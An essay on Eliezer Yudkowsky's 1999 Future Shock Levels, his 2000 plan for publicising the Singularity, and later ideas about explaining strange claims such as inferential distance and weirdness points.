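# Yudkowsky's Future Shock Levels and how much to tell an audience about superintelligence

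## The five shock levels and the one-level rule, 1999

Future shock levels are a five-step scale for sorting people by the future technologies they can contemplate without alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who was then about twenty, published the scale in 1999 on a web page titled *Future Shock Levels*. It runs from SL0, for people at ease with everyday technology and little beyond it, to SL4, for people who can calmly discuss minds that far outstrip human ones. Yudkowsky advised against trying to introduce an idea more than one level above the listener's own. Superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, belongs at the top of the scale, and most of the public is at the bottom, so following this advice would rule out introducing most people to the idea directly.

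The name comes from the American writer Alvin Toffler's 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*. Edge's *From Here and Back Again* (2010) summarizes his thesis as "too much change in too short a period of time". Toffler expected the pace of change to cause "shattering stress and disorientation", and according to Hughes (2011), in *How shocked will you be by the future?*, he blamed it for most social problems. Slaughter (2001) wrote that the notion "never became intellectually respectable", though it helped people express widely felt worries about changing times. Toffler was describing people living through change, whose jobs, homes and families no longer lasted. Yudkowsky uses the term for the shock people feel when they merely hear about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

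Yudkowsky was writing for a small audience. In the 1990s, much of the serious discussion of radical future technology took place on e-mail lists, above all the extropians list. Extropians were a branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. They often discussed the Singularity, a term popularised by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky's early writing uses it to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and the people who wanted to bring that about called themselves Singularitarians. They did not expect the public to take it well. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted "a madhouse" if the change happened in public view and lasted longer than a few milliseconds.

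The difficulty of addressing outsiders was already on his mind. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, regretted writing only for people who knew the issues well enough to have taken a position or consciously refused to. Hughes traces the shock levels to many conversations with futurists of all stripes, in which Yudkowsky noticed that an implication one group took easily was too far out for another. So the scale began as one participant's impression of a lot of arguments, with no survey behind it. He sorted technologies and people together:

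| Level | Technologies a person can contemplate calmly | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred, the technological frontier as *Wired* magazine portrayed it | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, exploration of other planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
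| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading, total revision of the body | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity, Jupiter Brains, Powers, complete revision of the mind | Singularitarians |

In this list, nanotechnology means what the engineer Eric Drexler meant, machines that build objects atom by atom, which is far more ambitious than most of what is now called nanotechnology. Uploading means scanning a brain finely enough to run the person as a computer program. A Jupiter Brain is a hypothetical computer with the mass of a giant planet. The Powers are superintelligent beings in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* whose actions humans cannot follow. The 1999 list also includes Toffler's own book at SL1, alongside Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead*.

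The steps between levels are not the same size. Moving from SL0 to SL1 means getting used to gadgets that magazines already describe, while moving from SL3 to SL4 means getting used to a world in which humans are no longer the most capable beings. Rising (2008), in *Society in Motion*, the notes for an MIT lecture on Toffler, describes the transhumanist at SL3 as "focused on becoming the futuristic tech" and says that at SL4 "the world becomes futuristic tech". The levels rank technologies by strangeness but don't measure how far apart they are, which is a problem for any advice that counts in levels.

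### What a level measures

In October 2000 Alex Bokov, a fellow member of the extropians list, suggested that extropians and New Agers both score high on Yudkowsky's scale, and that New Agers merely lack the discipline of critical thinking. Yudkowsky (2000) corrected him on 14 October in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*. A level was supposed to measure what a person could take in stride, "not what you knew about". Somebody at SL2 thinks about SL2 technologies "without turning a hair". By that standard he put New Agers at around SL -3, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids".

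By this definition, being thrilled counts against you as much as being frightened does. But Yudkowsky conceded in the same message that nearly everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinates people, and said he should probably revise the page to match, "One of these days." He also used the idea loosely himself. In the message he gave galactic exploration as an SL2 technology, though the 1999 list includes only the exploration of planets. In his outreach plan of 2000, *The Plan to Singularity*, he directed readers who are "just in it for the future shock" to the parts they would enjoy.

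Even leaving fascination aside, it is easy to confuse being comfortable with an idea, knowing about it, and believing it will come true.

A self-described former Singularitarian, commenting on the blog post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, is a good case of comfort. This person was happy to talk about as wild a scenario as anyone cared to invent, and did not thereby expect it to happen. Another commenter compared a shock level to a fear of heights. Stand at the edge of a cliff every day for a month and the fear will fade, though you have learned nothing new about the cliff. (The comparison was a reply to the post's own complaint, that shock levels exist because people forecast a single outcome instead of a range.)

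Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, understood the coming technologies better than most people but was not at all calm about them. According to a *Washington Post* story of 12 March 2000, which Greg A (2000) and others shared on one of Yudkowsky's mailing lists, Joy thought new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations.

Yudkowsky worried most about the listener who believes every word of a careful explanation of uploading and then lies awake over it.

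The levels are defined only by composure, so they can't distinguish Joy's alarm, which came from thinking the matter through, from panic. Yudkowsky did see a difference. When the science fiction writer Charlie Stross remarked in March 2001 that the movement needed critics, Yudkowsky (2001) answered that one list member, Samantha Atkins, was a useful critic and that the people then attacking it were not. In his view, asking "tough *creative* questions" took some intelligence and some "future-shock-adaption"; people without those were "just panicking over the basics". So he wanted calm because it lets people reason, and a calm person could still object. But the five levels don't record this difference, and a speaker who relies on them could easily mistake someone who has understood an idea and judged it dangerous for someone who has failed to cope with it.

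### The one-level rule

Yudkowsky used the scale to predict which explanations would go wrong. He wrote that it is hard to introduce anyone to an idea more than one shock level above their own. His example was a person who still worries about virtual reality, at the low end of SL1. You can safely explain medical immortality to this person, which is at the low end of SL2, but not nanotechnology, which is SL3, or uploading, which is near the top of SL3. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the listener might well believe you, but said they would still be frightened.

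That last point makes the rule unusual. Speakers with strange claims mostly worry that the audience will dismiss them as cranks, but this rule is meant for listeners who take the claim seriously and cannot bear it. Later retellings lost this. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member of the lists remembered Yudkowsky writing that most people are "unable to think coherently" about technology too many levels above what they already know about. That version is about confusion rather than fear, and about what people know rather than what they are comfortable with. The two versions may be connected if frightened people think badly, which is roughly what Yudkowsky was claiming about his critics in 2001. But a better explanation would help a confused listener, while it could make things worse for a frightened one by removing the doubt that had kept the idea from feeling real.

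The Singularity is four levels above a politician at SL0. Under a literal reading of the rule, someone would have to make the politician comfortable with virtual reality, then medical immortality, then uploading or human-equivalent AI, before raising the Singularity. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of how long a person takes to climb one level. He also framed the rule for a speaker who knows the listener, whereas a web page or newspaper interview reaches people at every level at once. On a strict reading, only extropians and transhumanists were ready to hear about superintelligence, and most of them already had. It is not very surprising that by 2000, when Yudkowsky was planning how to reach the public, he had loosened the limit to two levels.

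One way to follow the rule is to choose the audience. Yudkowsky started a separate mailing list for the most shocking material and named it SL4, after the top of the scale. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, it split off from the extropians list so that people could discuss such material coherently, and whether advanced AI would be dangerous by default became one of its main subjects. It was running by March 2000, when members were discussing Joy. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderators who preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. SL4 also had a chat room. According to its page, the room was "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the list, but the helpful stranger answering a newcomer's questions might badly misunderstand the Singularity.

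This kind of filter spares the regulars from explaining themselves, but it doesn't help the politician at SL0. It may make an eventual conversation with that politician harder, since people who talk only to others at SL4 get little practice talking to anyone else.

The other way is to change the message. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology, publicised the scale in a short notice and called it, "or one very like it", a key tool of "memetic engineering". This means deliberately shaping memes, in the older sense of ideas that spread from person to person. The institute invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance" and took care not to endorse any level as the correct one. It also suggested that careful wording can move people up the scale, and that somebody could rewrite the SL4 ideas to make them friendlier to newcomers, which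 the rule doesn't mention.

If wording matters that much, the distance between a listener and an idea depends partly on the speaker, and a fixed limit of one level can only be a rule of thumb for explanations of ordinary quality. The institute's test for finding your level also drifted from Yudkowsky's. It suggested that you have probably picked correctly when the lower levels seem boring and the higher ones look flaky. But boredom is about interest and "flaky" is about credibility, so someone could find uploading flaky without being at all alarmed by it.

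### Hours of sleep

The rule reflects a general idea about persuasion, that a speaker who asks for too much can get less as a result. The psychologists Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko (1966) tested that idea in *Communicator Discrepancy, Source Credibility, and Opinion Change*. They had students read an essay on how many hours of sleep people need each night, which most people already believe is about eight. The essay came in nine versions, recommending eight hours, seven, and so on down to none. Some students were told that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others that he was a YMCA director with no special knowledge of sleep. The students then gave their own view of how many hours a person needs, and Bochner and Insko compared the answers across versions.

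Persuasion increased as the gap between the essay's recommendation and the readers' view widened, then fell beyond a point that depended on the author. With the moderately credible YMCA director, the essay was most persuasive when it recommended three hours of sleep, about five fewer than the usual eight, and less persuasive at two, one or none. With the Nobel laureate, persuasion kept increasing as the recommendation fell to one hour, about seven fewer than usual, and dropped only at zero.

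The finding that a speaker can ask for too much supports Yudkowsky. Most of the other results fit a rule of small steps less well, because quite large gaps changed readers' views more than small ones did, even for the YMCA director. This is partly arithmetic, since an essay recommending seven hours can bring a reader who believes in eight only one hour closer to its position, however persuasive it is. Still, the results don't suggest that modest claims are best for a speaker who cares about how far the audience moves in total. The tolerable gap also changed with the speaker's standing, which the one-level rule doesn't account for. On this evidence, a famous scientist could start further up the scale than a twenty-year-old on a mailing list.

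In Bochner and Insko's results, the extreme claims persuaded less than somewhat milder ones, but this doesn't show that they backfired. In the strict sense, the essay would have backfired only if its readers ended up favouring more sleep than people who had never seen it.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to shock levels. Unlike hours of sleep, shock levels are not equal units, so nobody can say whether the distance from virtual reality to uploading is more like a recommendation of five hours or of zero. People can also check a claim about sleep against their own experience, but nobody has experience of a Jupiter Brain. Finally, each student read only one essay, so the experiment could not compare one large leap with a series of small steps, which is the comparison relevant to the rule.

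The largest gap between the experiment and the rule is that Bochner and Insko measured changes of opinion, while Yudkowsky warned about fear in a listener who may already be convinced. A student who came to believe that three hours of sleep is enough would have counted as successfully persuaded, even if the belief distressed them.

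## Yudkowsky's outreach plan of 2000

By the start of 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence and needed other people's help, so he had a practical reason to care how strangers took the idea. In *SITE*, a message of 1 January, Yudkowsky (2000) opened *The Plan to Singularity* to the public and gave 2010 as the target date. Most of the plan concerns software and fundraising, but one long section sets out a "memetics strategy" for which ideas to spread, to whom and in what order.

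Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology. He thought it might well arrive by 2010, expected war with nanotechnological weapons to follow, and feared that such a war could kill everyone. He believed the best protection was a mind smarter than any human, so it had to arrive before nanotechnology did. He therefore saw a public campaign against AI as a threat to human survival, though he later warned the public about AI himself.

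Yudkowsky wanted his outreach to win supporters and to keep anyone from organising against the project, which no group yet opposed. These aims conflict because vivid material that attracts a programmer who reads science fiction could also alarm a politician, and one magazine article may reach both. With so many competing audiences and deadlines, he wrote "I say we wing it", but still offered a rough order.

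### Technophiles first, the public last

At first he wanted to recruit founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers". He would target audiences at SL1 or above, preferably SL2 or SL3, through outlets such as the technology news site Slashdot, the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000* and the science fiction magazine *Analog*. He guessed that it takes at least 1,000 readers to produce one person likely to help at this stage, counting only people who read the piece. He expected an audience at SL2 or SL3 to do about ten times better. On those figures, 50,000 readers of a general magazine would yield at most fifty helpers, and 5,000 readers of a science fiction magazine could yield as many while alarming far fewer people. He based the 1,000 figure on an order-of-magnitude estimate from one of his own websites, but gave no data for the tenfold improvement.

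Yudkowsky planned a "Silicon Crusade" to convert Silicon Valley once a reputable organisation existed to represent the project, with articles in *Wired* and support from celebrities such as Eric S. Raymond, a leading advocate of open-source software. In earlier drafts he had favoured approaching people directly, but he gave that up because most of the people he wanted had a "don't-call-us-we'll-call-you policy". They would help only if they happened to read something and then got in touch, so a lot depended on that first article.

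Yudkowsky's plan left the general public until last. He wanted to start acclimatising them only when it became necessary, or when his side could withstand a public controversy. If the project could reach the Singularity without it ever becoming a "public policy" issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should." Most people would then have learned about the Singularity only once it was under way or over.

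Yudkowsky saw an ethical question in leaving out "the average guy", but in *The Plan to Singularity* he called it "somewhat moot". He argued that the idea was too powerful to stay among technophiles, and that if Singularitarians didn't spread it, somebody else would, which was his "But someone will" rule. This is a weak answer because if the quiet route had succeeded, the average guy would have had no say at all, and the question would not have been moot.

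The same rule did lead him to favour openness on the advanced websites, though he thought toning down the message might make sense in print and on introductory pages. He expected opponents to accuse Singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity whatever they admitted to.

### Two levels, and then three

Under the original rule, anything more than one level above the listener was too much. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky raised the limit to two levels and softened the wording, telling writers to "try to minimize" bigger jumps. A newcomer's first article should contain concrete pictures of SL4 only if the audience is at SL2 or above, which matches the two-level limit. He also let writers ignore all of this advice "as circumstances warrant".

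He gave no argument for choosing two, and he doesn't seem to have been confident of it. Five days after publishing the plan, he discussed readers who "smirk and flip the page" with Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer. In Broderick's experience, most readers do this when a writer flatly announces the things transhumanists take for granted. Yudkowsky asked how much future shock it takes: "one shock level? Two shock levels?" He called such questions fundamental and did not expect Broderick to know the answers. He was now asking about readers who dismiss the ideas, whereas in 1999 he had worried about listeners who believe them and are frightened.

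Yudkowsky put most people at SL0. With a one-level limit, a speaker could take that audience as far as virtual reality (SL1), and with a two-level limit, as far as medical immortality (SL2). Neither level includes smarter-than-human minds. Yudkowsky conceded that below SL3 "it's not possible to say much about the Singularity", and that the general audience might have to jump three levels. That jump reaches nanotechnology and human-equivalent AI, but a concrete description of superintelligence belongs to SL4.

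The rule therefore fails with this audience, because a speaker can't reach the subject without breaking it and losing its protection. Audiences do move up the scale over time. Yudkowsky asked Broderick how many people nanotechnology still shocked now that *Time* had featured it. But bringing people to the subject gradually would take years, and he had given himself ten at most. He also meant to put off acclimatising the public until events or funds called for it, and those events would probably involve a controversy, which is a bad time to introduce anything gently. The rule is more useful for deciding which audiences to leave until later, and that is mostly how he used it.

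He had also come to regard shock as useful in moderation. He wrote that future shock strengthens any reaction, "good or bad", so a first article needs enough of it to interest the few readers who might become recruits. He recommended that an article for an SL1 or SL2 audience include nanotechnology and AI but leave out the Powers. The writer could say that the results of enhanced intelligence are unknowable, but should omit the feedback effect, in which smarter minds build still smarter ones.

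This is stricter than his own two-level limit, which would let SL2 readers hear about the Powers. He also undercut it straight away. He suggested that writers who needed a quick dose of shock introduce the feedback effect by pointing out that computing speed doubles every two years and asking "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?"

### Three kinds of document

Yudkowsky's way around the limits of a single article was to spread the message over several. He pictured somebody coming across the Singularity in a magazine. The person might lose interest and stop, or finish the article and leave it there, or go to the web for more. People who go to the web start with the addresses in the article, and some of them keep following links for years. He sorted documents by where they fall on this path:

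| Kind | What it includes | Likely readers | His own example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-step | Printed articles, television interviews, pages that outside websites link to | Mostly people who have never heard of the Singularity | The TMOL FAQ, his questions and answers on the meaning of life |
| Second-step | Websites that the first-step material points to | People interested, horrified or amused enough to look further | *Staring Into the Singularity* |
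| Third-step | All other websites about the Singularity | Long-time Singularitarians, and newcomers who keep following links | *The Plan to Singularity*, *Coding a Transhuman AI* |

The examples were aspirations, as he had not yet rewritten his sites to fit the scheme.

Yudkowsky thought a first-step document should stay vague about what smarter-than-human minds would do and appeal to at least one of what he called the emotions of transhumanism, such as the courage to face the unknown. An article should also present the Singularity as an altruistic quest, partly because readers already at SL3 would have heard of nanotechnology and AI and needed something new. It should leave the existence of a group of Singularitarians, and where to find their mailing list, to second- or third-step documents.

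Concrete pictures of SL4 could start in the second step. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought much about how much shock this step should contain. *Staring Into the Singularity* contained as much as he could write at the time, though he had written it for SL3 readers. He held back very little in third-step documents. In *The Plan to Singularity* he discussed moving the project to Australia or China if governments regulated AI, and possibly taking it underground.

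### What gets repeated

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for caution was that readers would pass on what they had read. He thought that an individual working through a carefully built argument could understand it "no matter how high the level of future shock". But people rarely remember a whole argument, so when they describe an article to friends, they repeat the striking parts in whatever order these come to mind. He wanted everything in a first-step document to be simple and innocuous enough to be retold this way without causing "panic and opposition".

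Reporters do the same thing to a much larger audience. A friendly author, himself a Singularitarian, had already quoted an exciting concluding paragraph of Yudkowsky's without the reasoning that led up to it. Yudkowsky accepted that a journalist could also quote the second- and third-step pages out of context. He hoped that busy or careless reporters would stop at the first step, and he thought a diligent one who read further was entitled to report "the complete truth" as he or she understood it.

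This is a better argument for restraint than the original rule. It doesn't require anyone to guess a stranger's shock level, and it explains why an author might tell one person something in conversation and leave it out of a newspaper. But it applies to any claim that sounds worse without its reasons, including claims unrelated to future technology. It is also a reason to write sentences that hold up when quoted alone, though those sentences can still say quite alarming things. Yudkowsky warned authors not to weaken their ideas out of fear of being misquoted.

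### Invariance under the whole story

Yudkowsky knowingly recommended omissions, some for lack of space and some to avoid frightening people. His test for whether an omission is honest was "Invariance under the whole story". The content and scale may change between the short version and the full one, but the structure of the logic and the emotions must stay the same. In practice, this means that a reader who later learns everything should not feel that the first article was a lie. It also means that the author must not make statements he or she disbelieves, or invoke emotions he or she would not judge "fit for personal use".

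Yudkowsky's example was saving the world. In a mild version, a group of transhumans, whose intelligence is enhanced but still on a human scale, work for the common good and perhaps make scientific advances. In the version he believed, Powers that began as AIs rewrite the Solar System molecule by molecule. He held that the two versions have the same benefits, risks, hopes and fears, and differ only in how much future shock they give the reader.

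Yudkowsky ruled out describing the mild version to a nervous audience. It was not the Singularity he believed in, and a reader who later found out what he did believe would know that he had written something he thought false. He recommended leaving the form of the help unspecified, so that readers each imagine whatever they can at their own shock level. If they later meet the stronger picture, they will blame the difference on their own poor visualization and won't feel deceived.

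Any short description leaves readers to fill in details, and an author isn't being dishonest every time they fill them in wrongly. But Yudkowsky knew how they would go wrong, and he chose the vagueness partly for that reason. A surgeon who plans to amputate might tell a patient that the operation will "deal with the leg", knowing that the patient pictures a few stitches. The statement is true, but it still wrongs the patient, who might have refused if told the plan. So the vagueness is harmless only if knowing the scale of what is being described wouldn't change the reader's decision.

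How much change someone expects from the Singularity may not matter if they are a fellow activist. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky argued that someone who expects only very fast economic progress and an end to poverty should divide their efforts about the same way as someone who expects the whole planet to become nanocomputers. If both want the Singularity as soon as possible, they have the same work to do. But members of the public have to decide whether to allow the project at all, and many might welcome cleverer scientists but object to anyone taking the Solar System apart.

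The claim that the risks are the same is even harder to defend. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky described futures in which superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and "we get broken up into spare atoms". Benevolent people with enhanced intelligence might make terrible mistakes, but a reader who pictures them is not picturing this outcome. By his own standard, an article that leaves readers imagining the milder future has changed the risks as well as the scale.

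The advice to keep quiet about the group also does badly on the test. Someone who read a hopeful magazine article could reasonably feel misled on later discovering that its author belonged to a movement that was seeking recruits, hoped to avoid public debate, and had a plan that included ways to evade regulation. These facts about who is speaking and why involve no future shock, so an SL0 audience could easily take them in.

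Yudkowsky wanted readers to feel the appeal of the Singularity before they read about its dangers. He admitted that one could call this "leading someone down the garden path", but defended it as a way of helping people weigh a real risk against a real benefit. He said it would be unethical to use their attachment to the Singularity to persuade them that there were no risks.

### The journalists' objection

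Yudkowsky raised the main objection himself. Under what he called the ethic of "High Journalist culture", presenting only part of an idea to make a better impression is a form of lying, and the journalist has to give the public all of it and let them decide. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that this "would be hard to argue with" if it were 1990.

He replied that, because of the web, the full document was now the article and everything it linked to. A printed article could give a web address where anybody could read the rest, so it worked more like the blurb a newspaper prints to summarise its headline news. Readers could use the linked pages to second-guess the author's choices.

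This answers one part of the objection well. Nobody can fit every caveat into a magazine column, and a link is much better than nothing. Yudkowsky also put the uncomfortable material online under his own name, where opponents could read it as easily as friends. But the objection was about motive as well as space, and a link doesn't change why the author left something out. It helps only the people who follow it, and on his own account many readers would stop at the end of the article. They had little reason to look further, since nothing in the article would have suggested that the full story was much stranger. He noted that some publishers resist even a hint that there is more to a subject than the article covers, because they think readers want only "the illusion of understanding".

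In the exchange with Broderick, Yudkowsky also asked whether the people who flip the page were ones he cared about or "the guys who I'd rather stayed in the dark". He asked this in an informal message, so it shouldn't carry too much weight. But it fits his plan. He hoped some audiences would never take an interest, and the links were not really meant to draw those audiences in.

### The Ten Suggestions

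In *Memetics*, a message of 2 January, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed the strategy into ten mock commandments for fellow transhumanists. In the third, he told them to convey enough future shock for the audience to feel it, but not so much that the audience "runs screaming into the night". This version does not use the levels. A speaker has to judge how much to convey from the audience's reaction, and conveying too little is also a mistake.

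Robert Bradbury, another transhumanist, complained that this took half the fun out of it. Yudkowsky replied that if he were writing real commandments, the first would be to enjoy your work without indulging yourself at the expense of your ultimate goals. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, told Yudkowsky that far too many of their colleagues missed the third point and either scared people away or came across as "space cadets". The eighth and ninth suggestions were to include web references and to put caveats on those pages, and Sandberg pointed out that somebody had to write the pages.

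The tenth suggestion repeats the honesty test. Whatever a speaker says must be true, and each emotion and cognitive structure it creates must be "invariant under the impact of the whole story". This is a little stricter than *The Plan to Singularity*, where Yudkowsky asked only that authors believe their own statements. A speaker who followed both the third and tenth suggestions would hold back whatever might scare an audience away, and would have to be comfortable with the audience learning it later.

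## From shock levels to inferential distance and weirdness points, 2001 to 2022

Yudkowsky devised the shock levels and the outreach plan while he still largely trusted a superintelligence to do what was right. In a December exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something really is the moral thing to do, the minds that come after the Singularity will do it without prompting. Bostrom doubted this, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. Yudkowsky granted that amoral superintelligences would be a serious problem, but saw no way to find out except by trying.

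Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages between 2000 and 2002. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he dates his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that people might want an AI not to kill them even if there was no true morality for it to discover. He treated this as a small problem to fix, partly out of fairness to Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and presumably did not want to die. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether an AI would be "helpful or hostile" and how to design a benevolent one.

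Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, places the full break later, in late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and saw that they would have been fatal. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, his old design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as "computers without programs to run". He admits there that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years, but the dates fit a December 2004 message in which he mentioned having once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

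In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to avoid frightening listeners because panic could harm a project he was hopeful about. Once he believed that a carelessly built AI would kill everyone, a listener might be frightened simply because they had understood him, and nobody could give that warning without causing alarm.

He had also come to see his calm as part of the mistake. He had been at the top of his own scale for years, and he now thought the danger "had never been really real to me".

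### Missing steps

Yudkowsky's best-known later advice on explaining strange ideas is about comprehension, and it appears in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, a blog post of 22 October 2007. *Inferential Distance*, on LessWrong, the discussion site he later founded, defines the term as the number of steps or concepts a person needs to share before they can communicate their point. When the distance is long and the speaker skips some of the steps, the listener thinks the speaker is crazy, and the speaker thinks the listener is an idiot. The remedy is to start from something the audience already accepts and supply every step.

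Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate inferential distances because humans evolved in bands of at most 200, where everybody had the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis is. He offers no evidence for this history, though the advice doesn't depend on it.

His main example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who has learned from the history of science to give simplicity great weight. Most other people find the argument only mildly interesting, and to them a biologist who treats it as decisive seems infatuated with a pet theory. In Yudkowsky's experience, explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more. He also warned them not to reveal that they are a dozen steps ahead, because the audience will find it condescending. This advice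 is hard to follow when writing about superintelligence, because a writer may well have to explain a dozen steps in one newspaper column.

A listener can be unshocked by the idea of superintelligence and still misunderstand it. By his own account, Yudkowsky was in this position until about 2002. He was already thoroughly used to SL4 ideas, so more exposure to them would not have helped. He lacked the concept of an optimization process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Examples include a human mind, natural selection and a physical effect in a science fiction story he was writing, which gave him the idea. Once he had the concept, he could see that a powerful AI might steer the future anywhere, including somewhere worthless.

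Other listeners follow the argument and are alarmed by it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls persuading a would-be AI builder that safety needed separate attention and that no choice of fitness measure for an evolutionary algorithm would ensure it. The man lamented that his carelessness had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this reaction self-important, but the man had already crossed the inferential distance, so going through the steps again would not have calmed him. Such a listener might need time or something useful to do.

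Inferential distance resembles the one-level rule, since in both Yudkowsky counts the steps between a listener and an idea. But the 2007 post doesn't mention shock levels, so the resemblance doesn't show that inferential distance is the rule's successor.

### Shock is not evidence

When a scale puts the calmest people at the top, they can easily come to think that anyone they shock is behind. Yudkowsky warned against a version of this in *Eutopia is Scary*, a 2009 post about imagining good futures. In his example, Benjamin Franklin, brought to the twenty-first century, would probably agree that life had improved but would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expected a successful future to disturb people from today in the same way if they arrived without time to adapt, because it would be better than the world they knew.

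Yudkowsky called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs. Most possible changes make things worse, so a proposal that horrifies people is usually a bad one.

Yudkowsky had tested his own reactions by inventing a fictional world that offended him. People there hide scientific knowledge and avoid discussing it in public, as they would avoid spoiling a film. He was drawn to this world, and began to suspect that he had designed his earlier, serious proposals to look safe and "sober". When a reader urged him to publish the story, he replied, perhaps half joking, that he had to ask whether it would drive more than 5% of his audience insane. So he still worried about readers who might take an idea badly. The post doesn't explicitly link to the 1999 scale either.

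### Picturing only one future

Peter de Blanc wrote about the scale itself in *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, which he reposted to LessWrong in February 2010. Citing "Yudkowsky1999", he treated a shock level as a belief about the future, with people at higher levels expecting more radical technology. He found it odd that people mostly move up the scale. If you expect to raise your estimate tomorrow, you should raise it today, so a rational person's estimates should move down as well as up.

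De Blanc's explanation was that people picture the single likeliest future instead of a range. He imagined a novice and an expert judging whether four technologies will arrive within a century:

| Technology | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | 20% | 70% |
| Faster-than-light travel | 20% | 8% |
| Psychic powers | 20% | 1% |
| Perpetual motion | 20% | 1% |
| Expected number of technologies | 0.8 | 0.8 |

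The last row is the sum of the probabilities above it. The novice and the expert expect the same number of new technologies on average, and disagree only about which ones. But if each has to describe one future, they include only what they think more likely than not. The novice leaves out all four technologies, and the expert includes only molecular manufacturing (nanotechnology in Drexler's sense). De Blanc says we then call the novice SL0 and the expert SL3.

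A commenter calculated that, if the four technologies are independent, the novice should give about a 41% chance to none of them arriving, 41% to exactly one and 18% to two or more. A novice who predicts that nothing much will change is therefore probably wrong by their own estimates. The expert should give 27% to none, 66% to exactly one and 7% to two or more.

On this account, a speaker should ask listeners to consider several futures and how likely each one is. That could help someone who has a probability in mind but is rounding it down to zero. Another commenter doubted that most people have even considered the possibilities de Blanc thought they were dismissing. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence hasn't assigned it a 20% probability that they could then round down.

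Commenters mainly replied that shock levels describe emotions, not beliefs, as Yudkowsky had said in October 2000, and that a person can rationally predict that a fear will fade. They also disputed the argument using de Blanc's own definition. Alice, at SL4, thinks Bob becomes more correct with each step up the scale, while Bob, at SL0, thinks Alice becomes more correct with each step down, and people do move both ways. Bob's ignorance could also explain a good deal, because Alice can predict how his beliefs will change as he learns what she knows.

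The premise has a further problem. In a later essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it a misconception that the direction of a change in belief should never be predictable. Someone who is 90% sure that a bridge is sound will probably become a little surer with every lorry that crosses, and has a small chance of becoming much less sure. These possible changes average out to zero, even though a rise is more likely. So a general drift up the scale is not in itself a sign of irrationality.

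De Blanc made an exception for SL4 because it concerns the implications of one technology, superhuman intelligence, not the sum of many. The novice's overestimates of psychic powers can't offset an underestimate of superhuman intelligence. His argument therefore explains least about SL4, the level most relevant here. The rounding error he described can still occur with a single technology, as when a listener gives superintelligence a 20% chance but plans as if it had none.

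### A budget for strangeness

Weirdness points are about the speaker's reputation. Wildeford (2014) gave the term, which was already in use, its standard explanation in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely*. Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, was writing for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good. He argued that people take strange opinions less seriously, and that one strange trait makes the rest of a person seem strange too. A speaker therefore has a limited number of points, and one who spends too many comes across as a crank.

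His example was trying to persuade all your friends to give half their income to MIRI (Yudkowsky's institute, under its later name), become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders. He guessed that you would do much better to choose one. He also recommended dressing conventionally and backing more normal policies that are almost as good. He suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and not talk about it much elsewhere. He said that the evidence was not strong and that he was sceptical himself.

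For superintelligence, this advice can contradict the one-level rule. That rule limits how strange any one idea can be, but a budget limits the total, so a speaker could use all of it on a single SL4 claim. Someone who dresses conventionally and holds ordinary views on everything else might tell a politician outright that AI could kill everyone. Wildeford also recommended two sales techniques. The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small request and builds up, much as the one-level rule does with ideas, while the door-in-the-face technique starts with a huge request and then falls back on a modest one.

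Much of the criticism in the comments was about the word "set". Social psychologists already had the term "idiosyncrasy credits" for a similar idea, and people can earn more of these credits. One commenter said that Yudkowsky had earned some by writing a popular Harry Potter fan fiction, and another replied that he had lost some with anyone who finds fantasy weird. A 2020 follow-up post, *Can you gain weirdness points?*, notes that psychologists define the credits by the expectations of a particular group rather than society at large. A scientist who has credit with colleagues may therefore have little with a television audience.

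Even within one group, it is hard to predict how people will react to unusual behavior. One man reported that wearing a dress in public seemed to win him points with progressives, his likeliest audience. A self-described progressive replied that the man had lost points by wearing cat ears at a workshop, but had later earned them back by sounding sane in conversation.

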